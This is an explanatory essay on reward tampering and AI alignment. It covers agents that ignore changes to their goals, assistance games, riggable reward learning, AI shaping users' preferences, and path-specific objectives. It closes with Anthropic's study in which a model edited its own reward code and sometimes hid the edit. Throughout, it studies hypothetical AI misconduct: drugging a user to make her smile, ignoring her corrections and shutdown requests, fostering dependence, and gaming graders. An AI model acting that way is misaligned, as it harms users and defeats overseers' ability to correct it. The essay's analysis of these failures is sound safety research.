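Everitt and colleagues can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering by combining belief-based rewards with a TI-ignoring agent. However, their result for current-reward-function optimisation depends on the causal diagram lacking certain arrows.

One assumption is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the agent's code, because the agent might then change its goal to convince them that it will cooperate. Changing the goal would be worthwhile if the results of cooperation served the agent's present goal well enough. The assumption is especially doubtful when human feelings help to produce the reward, because changing someone's feelings already changes the world.

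They also assume that the reward function is *uninformative*, meaning that it carries no information about how the world will develop. If a TI-considering assistant could learn something useful from its user's reaction to a change in its settings, it might change them as an experiment. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if its later selves will never look at the new settings.

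Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and places no value on what the reward function will be in future. Everitt and colleagues don't describe a failure here, but one is easy to construct. Suppose designers try to prevent tampering by adding a rule that deducts ten points at every step after anybody alters the scoring program. Even a TI-ignoring assistant would then have a reason to stop the user from correcting the program, since its current rules would deduct points for the correction. The 2016 paper considered punishing self-modification and concluded that it was unnecessary. Punishing it might also rule out useful changes, such as one that speeds up the agent's calculations.

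Everitt and colleagues expect that these assumptions often won't hold completely and want designers to check them case by case, so the approach is more useful as a checklist than as a guarantee.

### Good goals and trained networks

Even if every assumption holds, the designers still have to supply a good reward function, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant rewarded for smiles might leave its camera and program alone and still tell jokes to a user with chest pains, because that is what its reward function favours. The TI-ignoring agent in the grid gathers diamonds only because the user it passes knows that diamonds are the right thing to gather. Correcting an assistant's idea of happiness in the same way would require someone with a better one.

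The main objection to applying these designs today is that they are for planning agents, while current models are trained networks. The agents in the paper are short programs. The TI-ignoring agent considers every possible policy, predicts where each leads, scores the results with the current reward function and takes the first action of the best policy. An engineer can change Θ_t to Θ_k by editing one line, but a language model has no such line, only billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Everitt and colleagues say that their analysis covers only the training objective and leaves open whether the trained system adopts it.

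Developers could still borrow the idea for training. They could record what happened after each action and score it with a copy of the reward function saved before the action, so that rewriting the live program would not increase the network's reward. But they would have to prevent the system from altering the copy or the recording, which would require the kind of security measures that the design was supposed to replace.

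The theory of incentives is also about *optimal* policies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes between whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling something and why a particular agent acted as it did. A trained network may tamper out of a habit it learned elsewhere, even if an optimal agent in its place would gain nothing. Conversely, if Turner is right and reward was never the network's goal, removing the incentive may be unnecessary. This objection limits what the formal results show about existing systems, but it isn't a reason to avoid the designs when building an explicit planner.

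Everitt, Kumar and Hutter thought that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could be converted fairly easily, but that algorithms without one might be harder to convert. A developer may also choose between considering and ignoring changes by accident. They cite analyses suggesting that, of two standard algorithms for learning the value of actions, some versions of SARSA may produce TI-considering agents and Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones. A developer who picks one of these algorithms for its speed might therefore also determine whether the system resists correction.

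*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to networks that learn the value of actions. The method treats each surprising new experience as a proposed change to the agent. It trains two temporary copies of the network, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't, and scores how each would behave using the agent's present estimate of what is valuable. The agent keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. An assistant that stumbled on the photograph trick could therefore decline to learn from it. But the method has to start with experience that contains no hacking, because an agent that already valued photographs would protect that value too.

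## The view that people's reactions should count as evidence, not as reward

An agent that judges the future by its present goal still needs a good goal to start with. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people will rarely manage to supply one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

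A household assistant of this kind would try to do what its user actually wants, and it would treat her smile as a clue to whether it was succeeding. It would gain nothing by manipulating her into smiling, just as a doctor who wants a patient to recover gains nothing by cooling the thermometer.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, put this idea into mathematical form. Researchers now usually call the result an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose their actions, a^H and a^R. Both then score the same reward:

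R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

Here θ stands for what the human wants, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. The full definition also includes a probability for each starting situation, a rule for how actions change the world, and a discount on later rewards. The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it will make her some without wanting any itself.

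Russell points out that uncertainty about θ changes the machine's behavior only because the human keeps supplying evidence about θ. A machine that could never learn more about θ would do just as well to average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

The human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that takes this as a strong preference will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less to her than two paperclips but leads the robot to make 50 of each. Similarly, a user might exaggerate a smile so that the assistant notices.

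Finding the best strategies takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later system, AssistanceZero, as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero helped players in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

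### What a smile is worth

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its user is content with jokes at breakfast, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. According to its model of people, a content user smiles with probability 0.8 and a discontented one with probability 0.2. She smiles. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is content becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

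If she hadn't smiled, it would have fallen to 0.2.

Now suppose the assistant first puts a drug in her tea that makes her smile with probability 0.99, whether or not she likes the jokes. When she smiles, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.5

Drugging her lowers the assistant's expected score because it then learns nothing from her smile. Suppose it has to decide whether to go on joking, and the right decision scores 1 and the wrong one 0. If it watches her undrugged face, it will decide correctly 80 per cent of the time, so it expects 0.8. If it drugs her, it can only guess, so it expects 0.5. An assistant rewarded for the smile itself would have the opposite incentive, since the drug would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

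The assistant can't plan to make itself more confident that she is content, either. Before breakfast, it expects a smile with probability 0.5. Its confidence that she is content will be 0.8 if she smiles and 0.2 if she doesn't, which averages to the 0.5 it started with. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to the reward number. The agent uses the number to learn a utility function, and a constraint based on its own beliefs rules out actions that amount to wireheading.

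### When the model of people is wrong

The drug loses its appeal only because the assistant knows what the drug does. If its model of people leaves out drugs, each drugged smile multiplies the odds that she is content by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Five such smiles, treated as independent, raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The assistant then assigns a probability of 0.999 to her being content, even if she has been miserable all week.

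This can happen without any intention to cheat. If she smiles whenever a certain powder goes into her tea, and contentment is the only cause of smiles in the assistant's model, the assistant will conclude that she likes the powder and keep serving it. A faulty camera that showed frowns as smiles would mislead it in the same way. For this reason, *CIRL Wireheading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes the claim that an agent avoids wireheading if it uses its observations only as evidence.

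Everitt and colleagues explain why the assistant can't correct its model from experience. The assistant observes the powder and the smiles, but never the contentment, so it has nothing to check the model against. Suppose she smiles on 99 of the 100 days when she drinks the powder. That record fits the theory that the powder makes her content and content people nearly always smile, but it fits equally well the theory that the powder makes anybody smile, whether or not they are content. The designer therefore has to specify how people's behavior depends on what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, so that they are more likely to take better actions than worse ones. But a drugged smile isn't an attempt to achieve anything, so this assumption fails when the assistant has tampered.

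More data about her behaviour wouldn't help, even if it covered every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour, π, as the joint result of a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases:

p(R) = π

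They prove that for any reward function R, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. A user who drinks her tea and smiles might want to do exactly that, might want nothing and act by reflex, or might want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the actions that least achieve it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do, because the three odd ones are among the simplest that fit. The sensible account of her wants and biases is more complicated, and an account with all her wants reversed is about as complicated as the sensible one. They conclude that designers must add assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make. They think this may be feasible, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational and so must already share some such assumptions.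 Malik and colleagues' method allows for a human who isn't fully rational, but somebody has to describe how she departs from rationality.

### Learning that the machine cannot steer

A machine that learns its goal while acting on it may be able to push the learning towards a goal easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor.

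Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can then choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. The researchers call this learning process *riggable*, because the expected result depends on what the learner does. The child would still ask its mother even if this lowered its score by 1 point under either goal, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

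Now suppose that the parents agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Whichever parent it asks, it only discovers a fact that it had no part in making. This process is *uninfluenceable*. Let h be the history of the learner's actions and observations, and μ a possible environment. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ), saying which goal goes with which environment, such that

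P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the environments. The learner's actions affect what it finds out about its environment, but not which goal belongs to that environment. An assistance game has this property because nothing the robot does can change θ. The definition therefore says nothing about a user whose wants change, which Russell lists as an open problem.

It isn't enough to put the *odds* beyond the learner's control. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards and earn the point for losing instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but the agent will swap because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

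### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A machine told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that function, but a machine told to maximise whatever function is in the envelope an hour from now can write it itself. We can remove this influence by telling the machine to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if we had never switched the machine on. It could still write its own function and put it in the envelope, but that wouldn't be evidence of what people would have written.

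In general, the designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, such as asking the user one neutral question and then standing still. The machine works out what reward function she would have given it if it had followed that policy. It can then use any policy to maximise that function. If it drugs her and she asks for more of the drug, her request doesn't count, because she wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

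*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies this to a robot at a concert. The robot's task is to give wristbands to adults at the door, but it later earns reward by selling drinks to anyone who wears one, so it gives everybody a wristband. The designers then change the reward to depend on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it classifies as adults.

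Everitt and colleagues see an advantage over the assistance game. The machine can learn from experience to predict what a user would tell it, so the designer doesn't have to supply a theory linking her behaviour to her hidden wants. The prediction does require people to respond the same way in the real case and the imagined one. Another disadvantage is that the machine follows her imagined instructions literally, so it maximises smiles if that is what she would have asked for.

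Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid containing the two parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step subtracted 0.1 points. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it asked her. In one version, both agents could predict that either parent would say "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided asking, because its goal then stayed half "banker", and went straight for the money. By its own goal, it scored 4.9 points, but by the correct goal it scored −0.1. The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9. This shows the effect clearly, but the researchers had decided in advance that the mother's answer was correct, and the correct answer is harder to establish for a real user.

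The method is also unsuitable if people want to direct the machine as it runs. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to get a great deal right beforehand.

### Interrogation and ignored corrections

A machine that seeks evidence may use unpleasant means to get it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the causal diagram, an assistance-game agent's only reason to influence the information its user provides is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, since the assistant will ask her before it vacuums at six in the morning, but it might also interrogate her by force. An uninfluenceable learning process stops a machine from choosing what it learns, but doesn't stop it from speeding up the learning.

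The assistant cares about what she wants, and she doesn't want to be interrogated, but this helps only if the assistant has a fair idea of how much she would mind. Suppose thorough questioning would raise its chance of a correct decision each morning from 0.8 to 0.95. Over 1,000 mornings that is worth 150 points, so it will question her unless it thinks the experience would be worse for her than losing 150 points. According to a result Russell cites, a robot in an assistance game will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know, which offers some protection.

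Ignored corrections are more serious, because they would leave a mistaken assistant in charge. Suppose five drug-induced smiles have left the assistant 99.9 per cent sure that its user is content, and she now tells it to stop. If a discontented user is four times as likely to say this as a content one, the odds that she is content fall from 1,024 to 1 to 256 to 1, and the assistant is still 99.6 per cent sure. She would have to complain five times to bring the odds back to even. If the assistant assumes that complaints are a sign of tiredness, and equally likely whether or not she is content, no number of them will change its estimate.

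The same problem affects the off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an assistance-game agent takes an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should be off, which gives it a reason to comply. But it may ignore the command if it thinks the human is likely to choose badly. Researchers have disagreed about whether this is a fault, since people sometimes give commands by mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers it a fault and shows that errors in the programmers' description of the possible reward functions can remove the incentive to obey. He would prefer obedience to depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on a correct account of everything people might want.

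*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will respect shutdown requests under a set of conditions. Two of these conditions are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed, and that the agent knows whatever the human observed before asking. The second fails if a user says "stop" because her doctor has found the drug in her blood, and the assistant hasn't heard from the doctor. However, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests that an agent which defers imperfectly may still protect people from the most catastrophic outcomes.

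Everitt and colleagues propose a better remedy that combines this approach with the agent that ignores future changes to its goal. The assistant would learn from evidence, but plan as if nobody will ever change how it learns. It would then have no reason to stop its user from replacing a faulty learning process with a simple rule, such as "pursue the reward function I give you". The user wouldn't have to persuade the assistant that she is right, but she would have to notice that something is wrong, which may be difficult if it has been drugging her.

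### Means mistaken for ends

Developers commonly train a reward function on people's choices between short samples of behaviour, which roughly treats their reactions as evidence. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in the usual method, which is that it can mistake a means for an end. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

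The error arises because people judge a sample partly by what seems likely to happen after it, while the standard method assumes they judge only what happens within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the method learns each situation's prospects and wrongly treats them as the situation's reward.

They show how much harm this can do with a world of three states. The ordinary state gives no reward and leads, after a long wait, to a state that is a means to the goal. The means gives −1 point per step, and the agent can stay there or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait averages 50 steps. An agent that keeps cycling through the states earns 19 points every 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function has one error: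 it gives the means +1 instead of −1. Under that function, cycling earns about 0.40 per step, while staying at the means forever earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and the human gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

An agent trained on a learned reward function did something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until the patient recovers. An AI that has learned to value the one-minute exercise could repeat it indefinitely, because a patient who recovers stops coming.

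The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state world, and the researchers admit that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. A company would also notice and correct an AI therapist that never cured anyone, though the machine might then get stuck on some other exercise. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a more general remedy in 2024, which is to fit people's choices with a model that includes their expectations about the future. Interpreting Alice's choice correctly with such a model requires information about what she believes vegetables will do for her health, which can't be inferred from her choice of dinner alone.

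## The view that people's reactions cannot be a neutral measure, because people can be changed

In an assistance game, nothing the robot does can alter what the human wants. Real people's preferences are less stable, and Russell later worked on this problem with Micah Carroll and others at Berkeley. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person's preferences change and that an AI system can change them.

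If an assistant's reward comes from its user's feelings, the user is part of the reward process, and securing the camera and the memory doesn't stop the assistant from changing her. It can hardly avoid changing her, since tea changes her mood, news changes her beliefs and good teaching changes what she enjoys. Her feelings in turn affect who she calls and whether she goes out, so Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function acts on the world only through the agent does not hold here.

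On this view, a person's smiles, ratings and reports of satisfaction cannot neutrally measure how well the assistant has served them, because the assistant has helped to shape that person. Hibbard conceded this about life satisfaction in 2012. The influence can also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that were still present after 14 days. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) concludes that a system is shaping people rather than serving them when it satisfies preferences it has produced.

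### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of states, actions and rewards. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. The system's action a helps to determine both the next state of the world and the next state of the person:

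T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so she can score the same event differently after she changes. If one policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and the designers must choose which reward functions count.

Suppose a household assistant can spend the next 30 days in one of two ways. It can help its user keep up with her friends, or it can make her dependent on it by gradually becoming the only company she wants. Dependence changes her after the first day. These are the scores each version of her would give to a day of each treatment:

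| | Original self | Altered self |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 6 |
| Dependence | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant helps her or does nothing, she remains her original self. The totals over 30 days depend on whose scores the assistant adds up:

| Whose scores count | Help | Dependence | The assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present self, day by day | 180 | 263 | dependence |
| Her final self, looking back | 180 | 270 | dependence |
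| Her initial self | 180 | 60 | help |
| The self she would have been without the assistant | 180 | 60 | help |

Counting her present self, which sounds the most natural because she is the one living through each day, lets the assistant accept a score of 2 on the first day in return for a 9 on every later one. Dependence is ahead by the third day, with 20 points against 18. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks follow roughly this rule. They compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the final-self rule, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

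The initial-self rule protects this user, but it would trap one who was already dependent when the designers recorded her preferences. Her initial self would score dependence at 9, so the assistant would pull her back into it whenever she began to recover. The rule can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the poet he has become scores every step at −10.

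Carroll and colleagues examine four other rules. A "privileged" rule counts one self that the designers select, which leaves them to decide which self is right. A short-sighted rule counts only today's score. An assistant following it would help the original user, since 6 is more than 2, but would keep a dependent user dependent. Shortening the horizon also creates bad incentives of its own, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later. A third rule counts the user's present self but forbids the assistant to divert her from how she would have developed without it.

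The most cautious rule, called ParetoUD, allows only policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as having no assistant. Of these, it rejects any policy that another beats for some self without being worse for any. If a day without the assistant is worth 4 to both selves, 30 days of help pass the test and 30 days of dependence fail, because the original self scores the dependence at 60 and having no assistant at 120. But the rule still permits an assistant to help for 15 days and foster dependence for the other 15, because the original self scores that at exactly 120.

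### The same numbers for an education

Suppose the assistant can either play the user songs she already likes or spend the month teaching her to follow string quartets. She now scores the songs at 6 a day and the quartets, which she finds dull, at 2. After the teaching, she would still score the songs at 6 but would score the quartets at 9.

This is the same table with different labels, so every rule treats the lessons as it treated dependence. A rule that counts the initial self prevents the dependence but also cancels the lessons, while one that counts the final self allows both. ParetoUD rejects a full month of lessons because the initial self would have preferred no assistant. Any rule that uses only these numbers must make the same choice in both stories, although most people would want different choices.

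Carroll and colleagues make this argument with the examples of Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom an AI trainer could make more active. At first, each of them values being left alone at 10 per step and the system's interference at −100. Once changed, each values the interference at 100. Over three steps, the present-self rule gives interfering a total of 100 and leaving them alone a total of 30. People tend to side with Bob as he was before the change and Diana as she is after it, but the two cases are mathematically identical.

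One objection is that the numbers are incomplete, because the user's deepest preferences may never have changed and the lessons may only have informed her about music. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should explain behaviour by stable tastes wherever they can. Carroll and colleagues accept that changes of belief or appetite need not count as changes of preference, but they doubt that anyone can recover a person's "true" reward function in practice, partly because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result about wants and biases. That is a strong reply for a system that people must build and train, but it leaves open whether the user has constant deeper preferences. If she does, the difficulty lies in measuring them.

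### Separating legitimate from illegitimate influence

If the scores can't show whether people have learned something or become dependent, designers need other information, such as how people changed. They also need to leave people free to change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately.

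One obvious test is whether the person consented to the change. Users can ask for music lessons, and people enter therapy knowing that it may change them. But someone who agrees to become a different person can't know in advance what the change will be like, and Carroll and colleagues cite philosophers who think such choices have no rational basis. The assistant can also influence whether a user consents by asking on an evening when she is lonely.

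Consent requires her to know what is happening, so many accounts of manipulation emphasise secrecy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. This test would catch an assistant that quietly stops passing on her friends' messages, but it would miss a guilt trip, an example from *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). If the assistant sighs that it had nobody to talk to last night, she may see what it is doing and still stay at home. The test could also classify harmless software as manipulative, since few people understand how their recommendations work.

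Engineers can often tell whether a system has an incentive to change its users by studying the training set-up, without first deciding which preferences are good. If changing the user raises the assistant's reward, they have reason to worry. But such an incentive can be harmless, since a tutor paid by results also gains when a pupil comes to love the subject. A language model may also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, because it has learned to imitate manipulative writing. Some definitions of manipulation therefore depend on whether the system *intends* the effect, in the sense of planning for it, but researchers have no agreed way to establish this for a neural network.

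Under a test based on harm, an assistant's action harms a user if she would have been better off without it. It is better to compare her with how she would have developed without the assistant than with how she was before, because people change anyway and a good news service is supposed to change what they believe. But how she would have developed has to be estimated. The test also still lacks a neutral measure of "better off", since the person she became and the person she would have been disagree about what that means.

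The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own later judgement. Dependence passes this test easily, with a score of 9. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge may have produced that judgement, and wanted her to approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD generalises his test to many steps and many possible selves.

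Pettigrew's version offers a way to justify the lessons. He distinguishes what someone values at a given moment from her overall judgement, which can give weight to what she will value at other times. The user may find quartets dull today and still want to become a person who loves them, while the thought of needing nobody but her assistant horrifies her. Her overall judgement then distinguishes the two cases, which her daily scores could not do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that momentary values and overall judgements can be separated so cleanly, since Bob's present horror of conspiracy theories may already include his view of becoming a happy believer. The test also fails people who can't imagine the benefit beforehand, as many can't before an education.

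Researchers who want to count harmful influence face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) defines one kind as a change in moral judgement that doesn't reflect the user's "authentic values", so anyone applying the definition needs a view about which values are authentic.

Designers can limit a system's influence without settling this question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. Slower change gives the user time to notice and object, but a limit on distance doesn't distinguish a shift towards quartets from an equal shift towards dependence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more its designers need safeguards such as disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. Reversibility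 is especially useful because the assistant can withdraw for a few months while someone else asks the user what she thinks, though this wouldn't help the pianist whose ambition the machine has permanently removed.

None of these tests is sufficient alone, but they don't all go wrong in the same cases. An assistant that hides messages, gains from the user's isolation and would have appalled her a month earlier fails several of them at once. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people regularly help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and an assistant might learn to do the same. The lack of a neutral measure is a less serious problem for a system that asks before making large changes than for one that maximises a score as hard as it can.

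### What a happiness score leaves out

The scores so far could stand for anything the user cares about, but a score that measures only how happy she feels leaves out more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. Someone floating in its tank could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. If pleasant experience were all that mattered, people would have no reason to refuse the machine. Nozick thought they do have reasons, because they want to write the novel and be a certain kind of person, as well as to feel as if they had. An assistant that maximised its user's happy feelings would connect her to the machine even if she had those reasons to refuse.

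Even without a machine, she could become content with very little. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form when they unintentionally adjust their wants to what they can get. The title comes from Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman who has never been allowed to study may say that she doesn't want to, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. Her contentment is real, but it is poor evidence that she has had a fair chance. The machine that removes the pianist's ambition causes this kind of change deliberately.

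Adaptation isn't always bad. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted to what is possible, and it would be cruel to tell her that her happiness doesn't count. Her case differs from one in which a person adapts to an obstacle that somebody could have removed, but a happiness score doesn't record that difference.

Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can reply that a person may refuse Nozick's machine because she fears that it will break down or because she is attached to the life she knows. If she would hesitate to leave the machine on learning that she had always lived in it, her refusal to enter may show a preference for the familiar more than for reality. Hedonists can add that wanting something doesn't make it good for her. People learn to value truth and achievement because these usually make them happier, and then keep valuing them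 in imaginary cases where they bring no extra happiness. On this view, the contented pianist has lost nothing that matters, unless she would have been happier in the concert halls.

This position is consistent, and it settles whose evaluation counts by adding up the feelings of each moment. But it still needs a measure of feeling that the assistant can't distort. If the original user reports a 6 and the altered user reports a 9, the altered user doesn't necessarily feel better, because the change may have affected how she uses the scale. Carroll and colleagues show how fragile such comparisons are. If Bob knew that his scores would decide the matter, he could report −1,000 for the conspiracy theories instead of −100. The Bob who believed in them could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep exaggerating without limit. A hedonist would say that only actual feelings count, whatever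 either of them reports, but the assistant receives only reports and behaviour.

### Ignoring the reward that comes through the person

Designers might avoid the question of which preferences are best by giving the assistant no incentive to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if people can't easily write down a good reward for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for its effects along causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

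To score an action a, the designers first estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default action. They call this estimate Z_default. They then calculate

U(a, Z_default)

which is the reward the action would have earned if it had all its other effects but the delicate part had developed as under the default. In the 30-day example, the user's standards are the delicate part. The assistant calculates what a day of dependence is worth to her unaltered self, gets 2, and chooses to help.

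Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay in place whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

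The method requires the designers to draw the causal paths and decide which to ignore, which is particularly difficult when the reward stands for happiness. A joke makes the user smile by changing her mood. If the designers declare her mood delicate, the assistant gains nothing from telling jokes. If they let mood count and protect only her long-term tastes, the assistant gains from telling jokes, but also from slipping a euphoric drug into her tea. They would have to permit the path from the joke to her mood, block the path from the drug to her mood, and decide whether to permit or block every other way of cheering someone up.

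A more general drawback is that the assistant has no incentive either to cause or to avoid changes in the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system was rewarded for clicks, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences still drifted because an accurate system keeps showing people what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

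The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but that this stability could fail if the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise her. Proving stability is an open problem, and they point out that several earlier remedies also rely on it, including current-reward-function optimisation and rewards based on what people would have said.

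An assistant that is indifferent to every change in the user's tastes also has no incentive to teach her to enjoy string quartets. It gets no reward for the pleasure she would learn to take in them, so it plays her the same songs for the whole month.

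## Whether trained systems come to pursue the grader's verdict

Turner and Cohen argued about reward-seeking largely from theory. Researchers can now test it on language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on tasks that a grader scores. These models also write out some of their reasoning as they work. Most of the experiments use programming tasks, where the grader is a set of tests that runs the model's code. Code tests are very different from a camera that counts smiles, but in both cases the system might learn to do the job or to satisfy whatever scores it.

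### From flattery to editing the reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned small ways of gaming its reward would go on to tamper with the reward itself. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic's summary of their paper, describes a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model gained by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. In the last, which the researchers kept out of training, the model had access to a version of its own code and could edit the part that calculated its reward.

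The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid what it had done in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Turner has given the result as 8 in 33,000, which is closer to Anthropic's count of cover-ups than to its count of edits. Correcting the figure barely weakens his argument, since the model still left an unguarded reward function alone more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But the comparison with the helpful model is evidence against his argument. If that model's true rate were one in 33,000, the chance of seeing no attempts in 100,000 trials would be only about 5 per cent. The earlier stages therefore probably made tampering at least 45 times more common.

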